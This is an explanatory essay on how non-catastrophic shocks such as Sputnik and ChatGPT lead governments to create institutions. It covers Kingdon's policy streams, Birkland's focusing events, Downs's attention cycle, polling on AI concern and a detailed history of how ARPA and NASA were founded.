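# Sputnik, ChatGPT and other non-catastrophic shocks as triggers for new institutions

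## What a non-catastrophic shock is

A non-catastrophic shock is a sudden, widely noticed event that changes what people think a technology can do, or who leads in it, without causing mass harm. Governments mostly build new institutions for a technology, such as agencies or laws, after it has hurt people, as when a tanker runs aground or a reactor fails. Less often, they do so after an event that killed nobody.

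Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is the best-known of these cases. The Soviet Union put the 184-pound metal ball into orbit on 4 October 1957, and it harmed no one. President Dwight Eisenhower could not understand why Americans were so upset. *From Sputnik to the Moon* (Wolfensberger, 2007) quotes him telling his science advisers eleven days after the launch, "It's certainly not going to drop on their heads." Yet by the following July Congress had voted to create a civilian space agency, NASA, and the reorganisation of American science was well under way.

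Sputnik prompted the United States to act partly because the Soviet Union had launched it. Wolfensberger points out that Americans would not have acted in the same way if an ally such as Britain had reached space first. A full explanation also needs some theory of how governments come to act.

### Streams and windows

Most people who study such shocks start from John Kingdon, a political scientist who published a book on American federal policymaking in 1984. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon saw problems, policies and politics as three separate streams that can run in any order. He rejected the idea that an official notices a problem, the civil service drafts some options and the official then picks the best one. The problem stream contains the problems competing for attention. The policy stream contains the proposals that researchers, congressional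 staff and lobbyists have been circulating. The politics stream covers who holds office, what interest groups want and what politicians believe the national mood to be. A policy window is the short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, making a decision possible.

The streams move at very different speeds. Attention can jump overnight, but a serious proposal takes years because people have to argue over whether it would work, what it would cost and who would accept it. So a proposal often predates the problem it ends up solving. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs are the people who keep a proposal ready and attach it to a problem when a window opens. Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows close before anyone has used them.

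Three things can draw attention to a problem: statistics, evaluations of existing programmes, and focusing events such as crises or disasters. Kingdon thought focusing events were usually not enough on their own. In Wolfensberger's summary, an event may strengthen an existing worry, give an early warning that later inquiry has to confirm, or add to a run of similar events.

Kingdon's scheme is a metaphor, and scholars have used it loosely. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited this body of work, but only 334 that set out to apply it. They also quote an earlier review which found that scholars share Kingdon's vocabulary but not his definitions. The scheme is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a law for predicting when a government will act.

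### Birkland's definition

Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event precisely enough to test the idea. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, but his definition is wider than these cases. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) reproduce the definition in full in *During Disaster*.

The event must be "sudden" and "relatively rare", which excludes problems that emerge gradually in statistics, such as a slowly spreading disease. Only the public needs to be surprised, since Eisenhower's spokesman said that Sputnik had not surprised the administration.

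People must also be able to reasonably see the event as "harmful or revealing the possibility of future harms". An event that does no damage qualifies if it reveals damage that could come later. Sputnik did no damage, but Eisenhower conceded within days that the Soviets had rockets powerful enough to send warheads thousands of miles. An impressive event that suggests no harm to anyone does not qualify, however many people watch it.

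The actual or possible harm must also fall on "a definable geographical area or community of interest". A hurricane meets this condition because it hits a particular stretch of coast. This clause fits worst for a technology that might affect nearly every job, because the possible losers are scattered and may not yet know who they are.

Finally, the event must be "known to policy makers and the public virtually simultaneously", so officials have no head start over voters and journalists in deciding what it means.

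Strictly speaking, Birkland defined a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell in advance which events will focus anyone's attention. Many disasters change nothing.

### Three kinds of shock, and what they are not

In a capability demonstration, a working system shows an ability that most people did not expect yet. Examples are Sputnik and ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. An exposed vulnerability reveals a weakness in something people already rely on. The classic example is the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread through the early internet in 1988. In a breach of an ethical norm, someone does what the rest of a field had held back from doing, as when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. People were surprised less by the technique than by someone's willingness to use it on embryos that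 would be born.

The three kinds of shock invite different remedies: catching up, repairing, and forbidding. The kinds can also overlap, as when a program that finds security flaws in other software both demonstrates a capability and exposes a vulnerability.

Disasters have an advantage over all of these shocks in prompting action, because the damage itself shows why action is needed. Alexandrova (2015) found in *Upsetting the agenda* that foreign crises with larger death tolls were more likely to reach the agenda of the European Council, where the leaders of EU governments meet. Birkland's own cases fit this pattern. Outrage over the visible mess from the Exxon Valdez, the tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, pushed a stalled bill through Congress. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose effects were harder to see, brought less concrete results, though this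 may be partly because nuclear politics was already polarised.

A near miss is an accident that luck or a safeguard cut short. Something failed, so there is a fault to investigate. In a capability demonstration, the system works as its makers intended, and much of the audience may see it as good news.

An expert forecast is not a shock, because no event accompanies it. It can be correct and public for years without ever reaching officials and voters on the same day. DeLeo and colleagues decline to call even COVID-19 a focusing event in Birkland's sense, partly because experts had expected a pandemic and this one unfolded over months.

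### How a demonstration moves people without hurting them

A demonstration changes what people believe the technology can do. People also see that everyone else has just seen the same thing, which makes the subject much easier to raise.

Anyone could try ChatGPT for free and post the results. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about it from the first two months, by 1.6 million users in 117 countries. People in technical jobs tended to tweet about it earlier and more positively, while people who write for a living tended to join later and be more sceptical. The conversation grew more critical mainly because sceptics joined it, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. A shock can therefore draw people's attention to the same subject while leaving them as divided as before.

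The dispute over whether any demonstration could do more than that for advanced AI goes back to October 2017, when Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that none would. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can.) Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley sat students in a room with a questionnaire and let in smoke. Five of eight groups of three never reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students on their own reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for students placed with two actors who feigned calm.

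Yudkowsky thinks the students in groups feared looking foolish more than they feared a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but it creates common knowledge. Everybody hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody loses face by walking out.

Yudkowsky argued that no AI milestone short of AGI itself could serve as a clear signal to act, because somebody can always explain the milestone away. The impressive tasks that machines manage first will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so each success partly shows that the task was easier than it seemed. Experts had not agreed on a threshold either. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative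 answers. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) from MIRI, the AI-risk institute that published his essay, quoted his conclusion: "You can either act despite that, or not act."

Yudkowsky wrote that some leading scientists would believe in AGI once a system seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation", and that by then AGI would already be here. That detail has aged badly, since ChatGPT struck many people as smart in conversation and they went on arguing about how far off AGI was. But his main claim has held up rather well. An explainer, *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, lists chess, Go, the Turing test and making art among the milestones people had once proposed, and notes that machines passed them without a widespread sense that AGI was imminent.

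Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that fire alarms do not work this way even for fires. In filmed versions of the experiment, people stay in their seats while the alarm rings, and many wait for someone in charge to tell them what to do. Grace suspects that people often leave because of authority, or because of a rule written long before, when writing it did not look like panic. An alarm also gives nervous people a reason to cite other than their own fear. She thought GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, already did a little of this for AI.

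Grace argues that concern usually builds gradually, through evidence, discussion and a few people willing to risk embarrassment early. Her examples include the US National Academy of Sciences' 1976 report on ozone depletion, which preceded national bans on the chemicals responsible, and the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which grew out of a handful of scientists' worries. But a commenter in *Beyond fire alarms*, the online discussion of her essay, saw little evidence that people coordinate well before a danger arrives, and cited COVID-19, the Challenger shuttle and Chernobyl.

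This dispute matters less for the founding of institutions than it might seem, because an event only has to make the subject respectable for long enough that someone with a finished proposal can get a hearing. It can do that without convincing everyone that danger is close. Grace's observation that people write the evacuation rules in advance is very similar to Kingdon's point about proposals that are older than the problems they solve.

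### Deep Blue, GPT-3 and selection bias

On 11 May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Five of the six games sold out, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the rematch. A newspaper reporter quoted in Afflictor's *The Computer Has Caused Garry To Act In Strange Ways* wrote that the machine had "unseated humanity, at least temporarily". Ten years later, Hoekenga noted in *Mind over Machine* how hard it had been at the time to judge what the result meant.

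Nobody seems to have traced an American agency, programme or law to the chess match. Birkland's definition may explain why. The match was sudden and rare, and everyone heard about it at once, but it revealed no future harm beyond a small group such as chess champions. The winner was also an American company, so no foreign rival had pulled ahead.

GPT-3 did not meet a different part of the definition. It impressed people who followed the field, but OpenAI offered it through an interface for programmers, and most voters and legislators never used it. ChatGPT, released to the public two years later, was built on the same line of models. Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute much of its effect to the open web page where anyone could type a question. DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, had also been open to public view but drew far less discussion, which they attribute partly to more jobs depending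 on text than on pictures. GPT-3 also appears to have led to no new institution in Washington. Such absences are hard to prove, and a search of agency files might still turn up a committee or a budget line.

These quiet cases matter because of selection bias. People remember Sputnik as a shock partly because NASA followed, so a list of famous shocks will overstate how reliably shocks produce institutions. Research on disasters has the same problem. Alexandrova cites a study of the Belgian government in which about 40% of the large jumps in attention were related to focusing events. The share of focusing events that produced a jump is a different number, and it could be tiny. For example, the earthquake in Haiti in January 2010 killed more than 200,000 people, but European leaders spent their next summit on the Greek debt crisis and did not discuss the earthquake.

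Estimating how often non-catastrophic shocks lead to new institutions requires a list of all such shocks, including the forgotten ones. Without that list, the well-known cases can show how a shock leads to an institution, but not how likely it is to do so.

### The attribution test

Even when an institution did follow, the shock may not have been the reason. Four questions help to separate the two:

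1. What was already under way before the shock?
2. What did the shock change?
3. What powers did the new body or rule receive?
4. What remains of it today?

Timing alone is not enough to establish that a shock caused what followed it. When Sputnik went up, the United States already had a satellite programme, with a test launch planned for December 1957 and a fully instrumented satellite for the following March. An American satellite in early 1958 would therefore have come after Sputnik without being a result of it. Kingdon's theory implies that this will happen often. If policy entrepreneurs wait with finished proposals for a suitable event, new bodies will appear soon after events even where the event affected little more than the timing.

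Asking about powers helps avoid another mistake, which is to treat a law passed after an event as evidence that anyone learned from it. DeLeo and colleagues warn against this because many such laws only send more money to existing programmes. A new office with an impressive name may have no authority except to publish advice. Asking what remains then separates bodies that lasted from those that closed once public attention faded.

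A shock can still matter when the plans adopted after it are old. Bills on oil-spill clean-up had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years when the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and it took the spill to get a law passed.

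## How public attention fades and what it leaves behind

Policy windows close largely because the public loses interest. A few years after Americans became alarmed about pollution, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that public interest in a domestic problem rises and falls in a fairly regular pattern, whether or not the problem is getting better. He called this the issue-attention cycle.

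### Downs's five stages

In the pre-problem stage, something is badly wrong and a few experts are alarmed, but most people have not noticed. Downs thought conditions were usually worse at this stage than after the public took an interest. His examples were racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States.

The next stage is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". A dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, makes the public aware of the problem, and people quickly become confident that the government can solve it. Downs attributed this confidence to American political culture, in which voters press their leaders to claim that every problem has a solution.

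In the third stage people gradually realise that a solution would take money and would also require large groups to give something up. Cars cause a great deal of smog, for example, and millions of people want to keep driving them. Sometimes a technical fix removes the harm and requires only money, but Downs thought the most pressing social problems usually benefited somebody.

Interest then declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By this time another problem has usually reached the stage of alarm, and it attracts more attention because it is new.

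In the final, post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. But the government may have created new bodies and programmes while interest was high, and Downs wrote that these "almost always persist" and often have some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created early in President Johnson's War on Poverty. It still existed in 1972, and many of its programmes had done well on far less money than was needed to reduce poverty decisively. The Community Services Administration replaced the office only three years later, in 1975.

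Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. Those that do tend to hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, much more than they hurt everyone else. They result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They are also not exciting in themselves, or have stopped being exciting. People paid attention to the causes of riots while television showed riots every night, and lost interest when the riots (or the coverage) stopped.

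Sputnik fits these conditions poorly. Soviet missiles threatened the whole country rather than a minority, and a satellite passing overhead was very exciting. Downs was also writing about domestic problems, so his account does not cover a foreign rival that might soon do something new. AI fits the conditions better because many people benefit from it and the losses may fall on particular occupations, although new systems can still be exciting.

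The environment, Downs's example, did lose its place at the top of the public's concerns. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, reviewed a decade of polls and found that people had mostly stopped naming pollution when asked about the country's biggest problems, though support for environmental protection had held up. In a January 1996 poll that the institute later described, 12% of Americans listed air and water pollution among their top concerns, compared with 47% for crime.

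### Counting what governments build

Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by counting changes to the organisation of the US federal government. Peters and Hogwood also pointed out that Downs did not make clear whether the public discovers the costs before or after the government acts. If people find out afterwards, the new agencies already exist by the time enthusiasm fades, and the loss of enthusiasm does not by itself abolish them.

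Their data came from the *U.S. Government Manual*, the official handbook of federal bodies, which has an appendix listing organisational changes. They coded every change between 4 March 1933 and 1 July 1982, and went through the rest of the handbook for new bodies that the appendix had missed. This gave them 2,071 events of three types:

- **Initiation:** the government creates a new organisation.
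- **Succession:** it replaces an organisation with one or more others that deal with similar problems or serve similar people.
- **Termination:** it abolishes an organisation without replacing it.

Peters and Hogwood record no event when a body carries on with the same task, which they call maintenance. They did all the coding themselves and said that some decisions were matters of judgement, though mostly about which kind of succession had taken place.

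They then sorted the events by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak, but at different times: agriculture and public works in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare and transport in the 1960s, and energy and health in the 1970s. The share of an area's events that fell in its peak decade ranged from 29% for natural resources to 67% for the environment.

Downs predicted that a problem would get more attention after its peak than before it. Peters and Hogwood could check this only for areas that peaked in the middle of their period, because their data didn't cover the years before a 1930s peak or after a 1970s peak. They named five such areas: defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport. On average, organisational activity in these areas was 66% greater after the peak decade than before it.

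The later counts behind that figure are inflated because the study's "1930s" cover less than seven years and its "1970s" run for twelve and a half. Dividing the counts by the number of years gives about 1.0 events a year in welfare before its peak and 2.0 after, so the rise there is real, but in transport the rate falls from 2.2 to 1.8. It is doubtful that education belongs in the group, because it had the most total events in the 1970s. The rate in defence more than doubled, but the Cold War sustained activity there.

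The counts also clarify what "almost always persist" means. The tables add up to 786 initiations and 973 successions, which leaves 312 terminations. Outright abolition was therefore uncommon, and replacement was more common than creation. In commerce, successions rose from 38% of events in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s, as officials reorganised what the New Deal had built in a hurry. A government body with roughly the same task usually persists, but it is often not the original one. The totals cannot be used to calculate the survival rate of a typical agency, since one body may go through several successions. Other researchers have studied survival directly (see *Why some of these institutions last*).

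Finally, Peters and Hogwood compared the peaks in organisational activity with public opinion. In 79 polls between 1935 and 1981, Gallup asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and the answers covered twelve of the policy areas. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of the twelve, in the decade after in four, and in the decade before only in welfare. The creation of new bodies followed opinion less closely, peaking before public concern in three areas, including housing and economic policy. The pattern is consistent with governments responding to the public, but twelve comparisons by decade cannot establish that they did.

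### Why Sputnik is missing

Although Sputnik was launched in the 1950s, no policy area peaked in that decade. It had 293 events, the fewest of any decade, fewer even than the shortened 1930s. Peters and Hogwood took this as confirmation of the Eisenhower administration's reputation for inactivity.

Part of the explanation is that the events are counted by decade. Sputnik went up in October 1957, little more than two years before the decade ended, so anything that took longer than that to set up counts towards the 1960s. A burst of activity that doubled the normal rate for two years would raise the decade's total by only a fifth. Counting the same events by year would show whether 1958 stands out.

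The categories also make the effect hard to find, because none covered science or space. A space agency would have fallen under defence, where the Second World War had produced 250 events in the 1940s, or under "other". The "other" category had 19 initiations in the 1950s, compared with 7 in the 1940s and 14 in the 1960s, so it may contain some of the missing effect.

The count also doesn't measure size. NASA and a small advisory office would each add one initiation, and a law that channeled large sums through an existing office would add none. Peters and Hogwood avoided using budgets because they can grow simply when more people qualify for a benefit. They acknowledged the drawback of their approach, citing the Army Corps of Engineers, which greatly changed its approach to the environment with little change to its structure.

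The New Deal and the Second World War reorganised whole areas of government, and their peaks are obvious even in figures this coarse. Sputnik has no such peak, so whatever effect it had came through a small number of bodies.

### Punctuated equilibrium

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain the same rises and falls differently. In their 1993 theory of punctuated equilibrium, named after an idea in evolutionary biology, most policies hardly change for years, and then a few change very fast.

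The long quiet periods arise because a government cannot attend to everything at once. As Paul Cairney (2011) explains in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on the theory, small groups of officials and lobbyists handle most subjects out of public view. If they agree on what the problem is and can persuade everyone else that it is dull or technical, they have what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. People the group shuts out look for a better hearing elsewhere, perhaps in the courts, another congressional committee or the press. If they find one, newcomers bring other ideas about the problem, and the monopoly can collapse.

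In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones compare the quiet periods to a thermostat, where a push in one direction produces negative feedback, a push back. In the fast periods the feedback is positive, so each change makes the next more likely. For example, politicians talk about the cost of medicines because voters seem worried, and voters worry more because politicians keep talking. Governments create or redesign institutions during these bursts, and the institutions then shape policy through the next quiet period, which can last decades.

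Both theories predict that new institutions will outlive public interest. Downs thought that the pressure needed to solve the problem fades with that interest. In punctuated equilibrium theory, however, a change can last after the public loses interest because a new group of insiders has its own reasons to defend it.

The mood at the peak is therefore very important. Cairney retells Baumgartner and Jones's account of American nuclear power, which began with a wave of enthusiasm in the 1940s. People expected cheap electricity and less air pollution, so the government backed the industry and left the details to its experts, the Atomic Energy Commission and a few friendly committees in Congress. Opposition grew from the late 1960s, including among some nuclear scientists, but the costs had taken about twenty years to become clear, and by then the programme was too far advanced to reverse easily.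 In environmental policy, by contrast, a wave of criticism led Congress to pass the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which gave campaigners better access to the courts and prepared the ground for the Environmental Protection Agency.

A technology shock can set off a wave of enthusiasm or criticism. If people are mostly excited, those who want the technology to succeed will probably control the new institution, and critics may need years to gain a place in it.

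Peters and Hogwood's figures only partly support the idea that institutions last for decades. In agriculture, 31 of the 38 events in the 1940s were successions, so many New Deal bodies were soon replaced. But a replacement can continue the same policy under another name, which a count of organisations would not show. The theory is also better at describing a burst of change afterwards than at predicting when one will happen.

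### A worked example with invented numbers

Neither theory specifies how fast attention fades, but which proposals pass depends on that speed. Suppose a shock raises public attention to 100, and attention then halves every six months. After *t* months it is 100 × 2^(−*t*/6). Suppose also that legislators drop a proposal once attention falls below 25, which happens after a year. Until then, opponents cut the proposal in proportion to the attention lost, so a proposal voted on when attention is at 63 keeps 63% of its original provisions.

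A proposal for an advisory office might need four months of work, while one for a regulator with inspection powers might need twenty, because more people will fight over it.

| Proposal | Months from shock to vote | Attention at the vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-month proposal, started after the shock | 4 | 63 | Passes with 63% of its provisions |
| Twenty-month proposal, started after the shock | 20 | 10 | Fails |
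| Twenty-month proposal, half the work already done | 10 | 31 | Passes with 31% of its provisions |
| Twenty-month proposal, sixteen months of work already done | 4 | 63 | Passes with 63% of its provisions |

If no work has been done before the shock, only the weaker body passes. The regulator can pass at the same strength if somebody has already done most of the drafting. It has no chance unless its supporters have done at least eight months of the work in advance. As Kingdon's theory implies, they may have done that work for a quite different purpose.

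Real attention does not fall so smoothly. Some laws pass with little public attention, through the quiet channels that Baumgartner and Jones describe. The threshold applies best to proposals with determined opponents, because these proposals cannot pass without public pressure.

### When new capabilities keep arriving

An oil spill is usually over before the political response begins. But a technology that has just surprised people may do so again within months, so public attention may recover before a slow-moving proposal is abandoned.

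Public interest in energy followed a similar pattern in the 1970s. Wolfensberger recounts Kingdon's example, in which interest rose after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, was waning while President Carter tried to sell his energy programme, and returned suddenly in the spring of 1979, when drivers had to queue for petrol. In Peters and Hogwood's data, 54% of all energy events between 1933 and 1982 fell in the decade that included both shocks. Most of them were successions, so the repeated attention led more to rearranging existing energy bodies than to creating new ones.

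In the invented example, if a second shock returned attention to 100 after twelve months, the twenty-month proposal would pass instead of failing, because attention would still be at 40 at the vote eight months later. But a new capability can also make a draft out of date. If the drafters need six more months to cover the new system, attention falls to 20 before the vote and the proposal fails. Frequent shocks therefore favour proposals that are simple or that do not depend on what the latest system can do.

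Renewed attention is not guaranteed either. Rauchfleisch and colleagues point out that ChatGPT gained further attention, and some respectability, when Microsoft built it into widely used products. Everyday use can keep people interested in a technology without a new shock, but it can also make the technology ordinary, and Downs thought problems lose public attention once they stop being exciting.

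Recent measurements of attention to AI do not show a simple rise and fall. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combines monthly American Google searches for 20 AI-related terms into an index. One common factor accounts for 58.8% of the variation in searches, and a second, accounting for 13.1%, separates a later surge in searches about generative AI and governance from earlier interest. The index correlates moderately (0.57) with answers to a survey question about how much people had heard about AI, but this is very weak evidence because it rests on only three data points. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found that coverage of AI in a database of 187 Swiss news outlets tripled over the study period.

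Searches and news stories measure interest, not political priority. The best comparison for priority is the Gallup question that Peters and Hogwood used. When Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 American adults in July to name the country's most important problem, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living. Fewer than half a percent gave an answer that Gallup classed as "advancement of computers/technology". The figure had been that low in every month of the year except April, when it reached 1%. The question probably misses some concern about AI, because Gallup has no separate category for it and someone who fears losing a job to it might answer "unemployment".

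People express much more concern about AI when a pollster mentions it first. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% held that view. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. But the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities before the November midterm elections, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). The 64% majority may help an AI bill once it comes to a vote, but it puts little pressure on Congress to hold that vote.

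## Sputnik and the founding of ARPA and NASA

Within a year of the first Sputnik, the United States had a presidential science adviser, a new military research agency and a civilian space agency. Parts of all three were older than the satellite, though some had existed only on paper. (For the 1958 education law, see *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*.)

### From October 1957 to October 1958

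Eisenhower's first aim was to calm the public. He told reporters on 9 October 1957 that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air". According to NASA's history of those weeks, he also privately saw an advantage, because Sputnik had crossed national borders without drawing a diplomatic protest. That was a helpful precedent for the spy satellites the United States wanted to fly. On 8 October, he had told the Pentagon to prepare an Army rocket in case Vanguard, the official satellite project, failed. The order took a month to reach the Army's rocket team in Alabama.

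The Soviet Union launched Sputnik II on 3 November. It carried a dog named Laika and weighed about 1,120 pounds, six times as much as the first Sputnik. Four days later Eisenhower announced that James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would be his science adviser. Under Killian, an existing panel of scientists moved to the White House and became the President's Science Advisory Committee.

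Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened hearings on 25 November into the American missile and satellite programmes. They lasted six weeks, and NASA's *60 years ago* reports 73 expert witnesses and more than 1,300 pages of testimony. On 6 December, Vanguard made its first attempt to reach orbit in front of the world's press. The rocket rose a few feet and exploded. The Army's team launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958.

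The LBJ Presidential Library's *October 1, 1958* (2013) traces the Senate's special committee on space directly to these hearings. The Senate created the committee on 6 February, with Johnson as chair. The next day, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy signed the directive establishing the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Eisenhower approved a plan for a civilian space agency on 5 March, sent Congress a bill on 2 April and signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July. NASA opened on 1 October, three days before the first anniversary of Sputnik's launch.

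### What already existed

The United States created a civilian agency for flight, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), in 1915. By 1958 NACA employed about 8,000 people and had a research budget of more than $100 million. Its leaders thought their founding statute already covered space, according to *The Budget Bureau's Administrative Doctrine and the Creation of an Independent NASA* (Finan, 2023).

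The US government had also announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a cooperative programme of earth science running from July 1957 to December 1958. It chose the Navy's Vanguard over an Army proposal that used the Redstone missile. After Sputnik, the Army insisted that its own rocket would have beaten the Soviets to orbit.

Officials had plenty of warning about how people would react to a Soviet satellite. A 1946 study for the Air Force predicted that the first satellite would have an effect comparable to the atomic bomb's, according to a history that ARPA commissioned from the consultants Richard J. Barber Associates in the 1970s. In 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, then an aide to Eisenhower, called the satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Intelligence analysts also told the president in November 1956 that the Soviet Union would be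 able to launch one after November 1957, a month later than Sputnik's actual launch in October.

Meanwhile, the armed services were competing to build rockets. The Army thought of missiles as artillery, the Air Force as planes without pilots, and the Navy as an extension of its carrier planes and guns. Wilkinson, in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*, reports that by 1950 they had more than 40 missiles in development, many for the same purpose. A round of cancellations reduced the duplication for a while, but it had returned by 1957.

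Reformers had been complaining about this for years. In 1954 a congressional committee under R. Walter Riehlman recommended that the defense secretary's office run its own programme of basic research, separate from the services. The commissioned history says the committee had in effect proposed an ARPA. A year later a commission led by former President Hoover concluded that the services were still relying on the ideas of wartime scientists. Killian told senators much the same in 1956, yet he had opposed putting all military research under one civilian organisation, and he later said he had not had an early version of ARPA in mind. In 1957 there was a waiting proposal of the kind Kingdon describes, but it was rough, and its supporters did not agree on the details.

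### How ARPA got its powers

McElroy took office five days after Sputnik. His main reason for wanting ARPA was to stop the services competing over space and missile defence. The commissioned history describes that competition as a thinly veiled fight over future military missions, because the service that developed a new weapon could expect to operate it.

The new agency therefore received authority over every American space programme and over advanced research on missile defence. Its appropriation was $520 million, part of which came from existing programmes rather than new funding.

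The military services and the Joint Chiefs of Staff fought the plan and won limits on it. ARPA had to stay small, place its contracts through the services and do without laboratories of its own. It had about seventy professional staff by June 1959. These limits began as concessions to people who did not want the agency at all, though they may well have helped it. Its admirers now tend to treat them as clever design. Van Atta's *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* lists small size among the features that suit the agency to risky research, and links the lack of laboratories to its flexibility.

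### Why NASA is a civilian agency

Eisenhower authorised ARPA's space projects for only one year, while the government decided who should run them permanently. The Pentagon expected to keep them. It argued mainly that military control would be faster, because the services and their contractors already had the rockets and most of the engineers, and a second agency would require constant coordination. Wernher von Braun, who led the Army's rocket engineers, argued that civilian control would be a "terrible mistake".

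The White House answered that military needs should not decide what the country explored. It also wanted to show other countries that American aims in space were peaceful.

Historians disagree about how Eisenhower reached this position. Wang (2015) writes in *Sputnik Moments* that Eisenhower first wanted the space program inside the Defense Department, because he feared an expensive series of stunts, and that Killian's scientists talked him out of it. Finan writes that Eisenhower had agreed to civilian control by mid-December, and cites Killian's suspicion that he had reached that view on his own. Both accounts can be right only if Eisenhower changed his mind within about ten weeks of the launch.

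The Bureau of the Budget, which at that time advised presidents on how to organise federal agencies as well as on money, did the planning. In February 1958 its staff compared four options. They rejected the Pentagon because most civilian projects had little to do with defence, and the Atomic Energy Commission because it specialised in nuclear energy, while rockets would run on chemical fuel. A new Department of Science and Technology, proposed by Senator Hubert Humphrey, would take too long to set up. The remaining option was to build a larger agency around NACA.

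NACA answered to a committee of scientists and engineers, and at first Killian and most of his colleagues wanted to run the space agency in the same way. The Bureau's planners insisted on a single head, appointed by the president, whom everyone could hold responsible if things went wrong. They thought a committee would be too slow and NACA's leaders too inexperienced for such a political programme. Killian came round. (Finan's father led the planners, so he has some reason to stress their part, but Killian's own memoir also praises their work.)

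Johnson also helped. His subcommittee's 17-point plan, issued in January, called for a civilian space agency, which signalled that he would take on members of Congress who preferred the Pentagon. Congress added a presidential-level council to the bill to coordinate space policy, according to a note to the U.S. Congress's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1958). Eilene Galloway, a congressional analyst, also persuaded Congress to make NASA an "administration" instead of an "agency" so that it could draw more easily on other parts of government. NASA absorbed NACA, Vanguard's staff and later the Army's rocket team. The Pentagon kept responsibility for the military uses of space.

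### How alarmed was the public?

Polls taken at the time show a much calmer country than the one in the usual story, where a terrified public forced Washington to act. Donald Michael, a social psychologist, presented several of them at a meeting recorded in International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). The commissioned history, by contrast, says that "shock and fear were universal".

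| Pollster and sample | Finding |
|---|---|
| Gallup, Washington and Chicago | 50% thought Sputnik had damaged American prestige |
| *Minneapolis Star and Tribune*, Minnesota | 65% thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days |
| Opinion Research Corporation | 13% thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36% that it was behind but would catch up, and 46% that it was at least level |
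| Sidney Hollander Associates, Baltimore | About 17% had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, with little change after the launch |

Explorer 1 launched nearly four months after Sputnik, later than the Minnesotans had expected. A reporter in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, found that people mostly responded to Sputnik with a grin and a joke. According to the seminar's record, any trauma "occurred in Washington and not among the general public".

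American Heritage, however, cites a Gallup poll in which half of Americans believed that the Soviets held the lead. The Opinion Research figures show almost the same share if the two groups who thought the country was behind are added together. But only about one person in eight called the gap dangerous, so a writer can use the same poll as evidence of either panic or indifference.

Letters to the press express more fear. James Broadhead told the *Los Angeles Times* that a missile attack could be a Pearl Harbor "only a million times worse". Another man warned *Aviation Week*, a trade magazine, that satellites might broadcast "transmutation beams" to ruin American warheads, and other readers wrote in to correct him. Wilkinson, who collected these letters, also found writers who defended Eisenhower or called for disarmament. But people who write to the press about a satellite already care about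 it, so the letters can show what worried people feared but not how many people were worried.

The polls also have weaknesses. Some covered only one city or state, and most asked about the first Sputnik, so they may miss a change of mood after Laika's flight and the Vanguard explosion. The journalist Samuel Lubell thought that people in New Jersey were less relaxed than they pretended. Still, nothing in these figures suggests mass panic. A Smithsonian curator quoted in Bunk's *Sputnik Launch 60 Years Ago Was Slow to Resonate With Americans* called the claim of immediate panic "hyperbolic".

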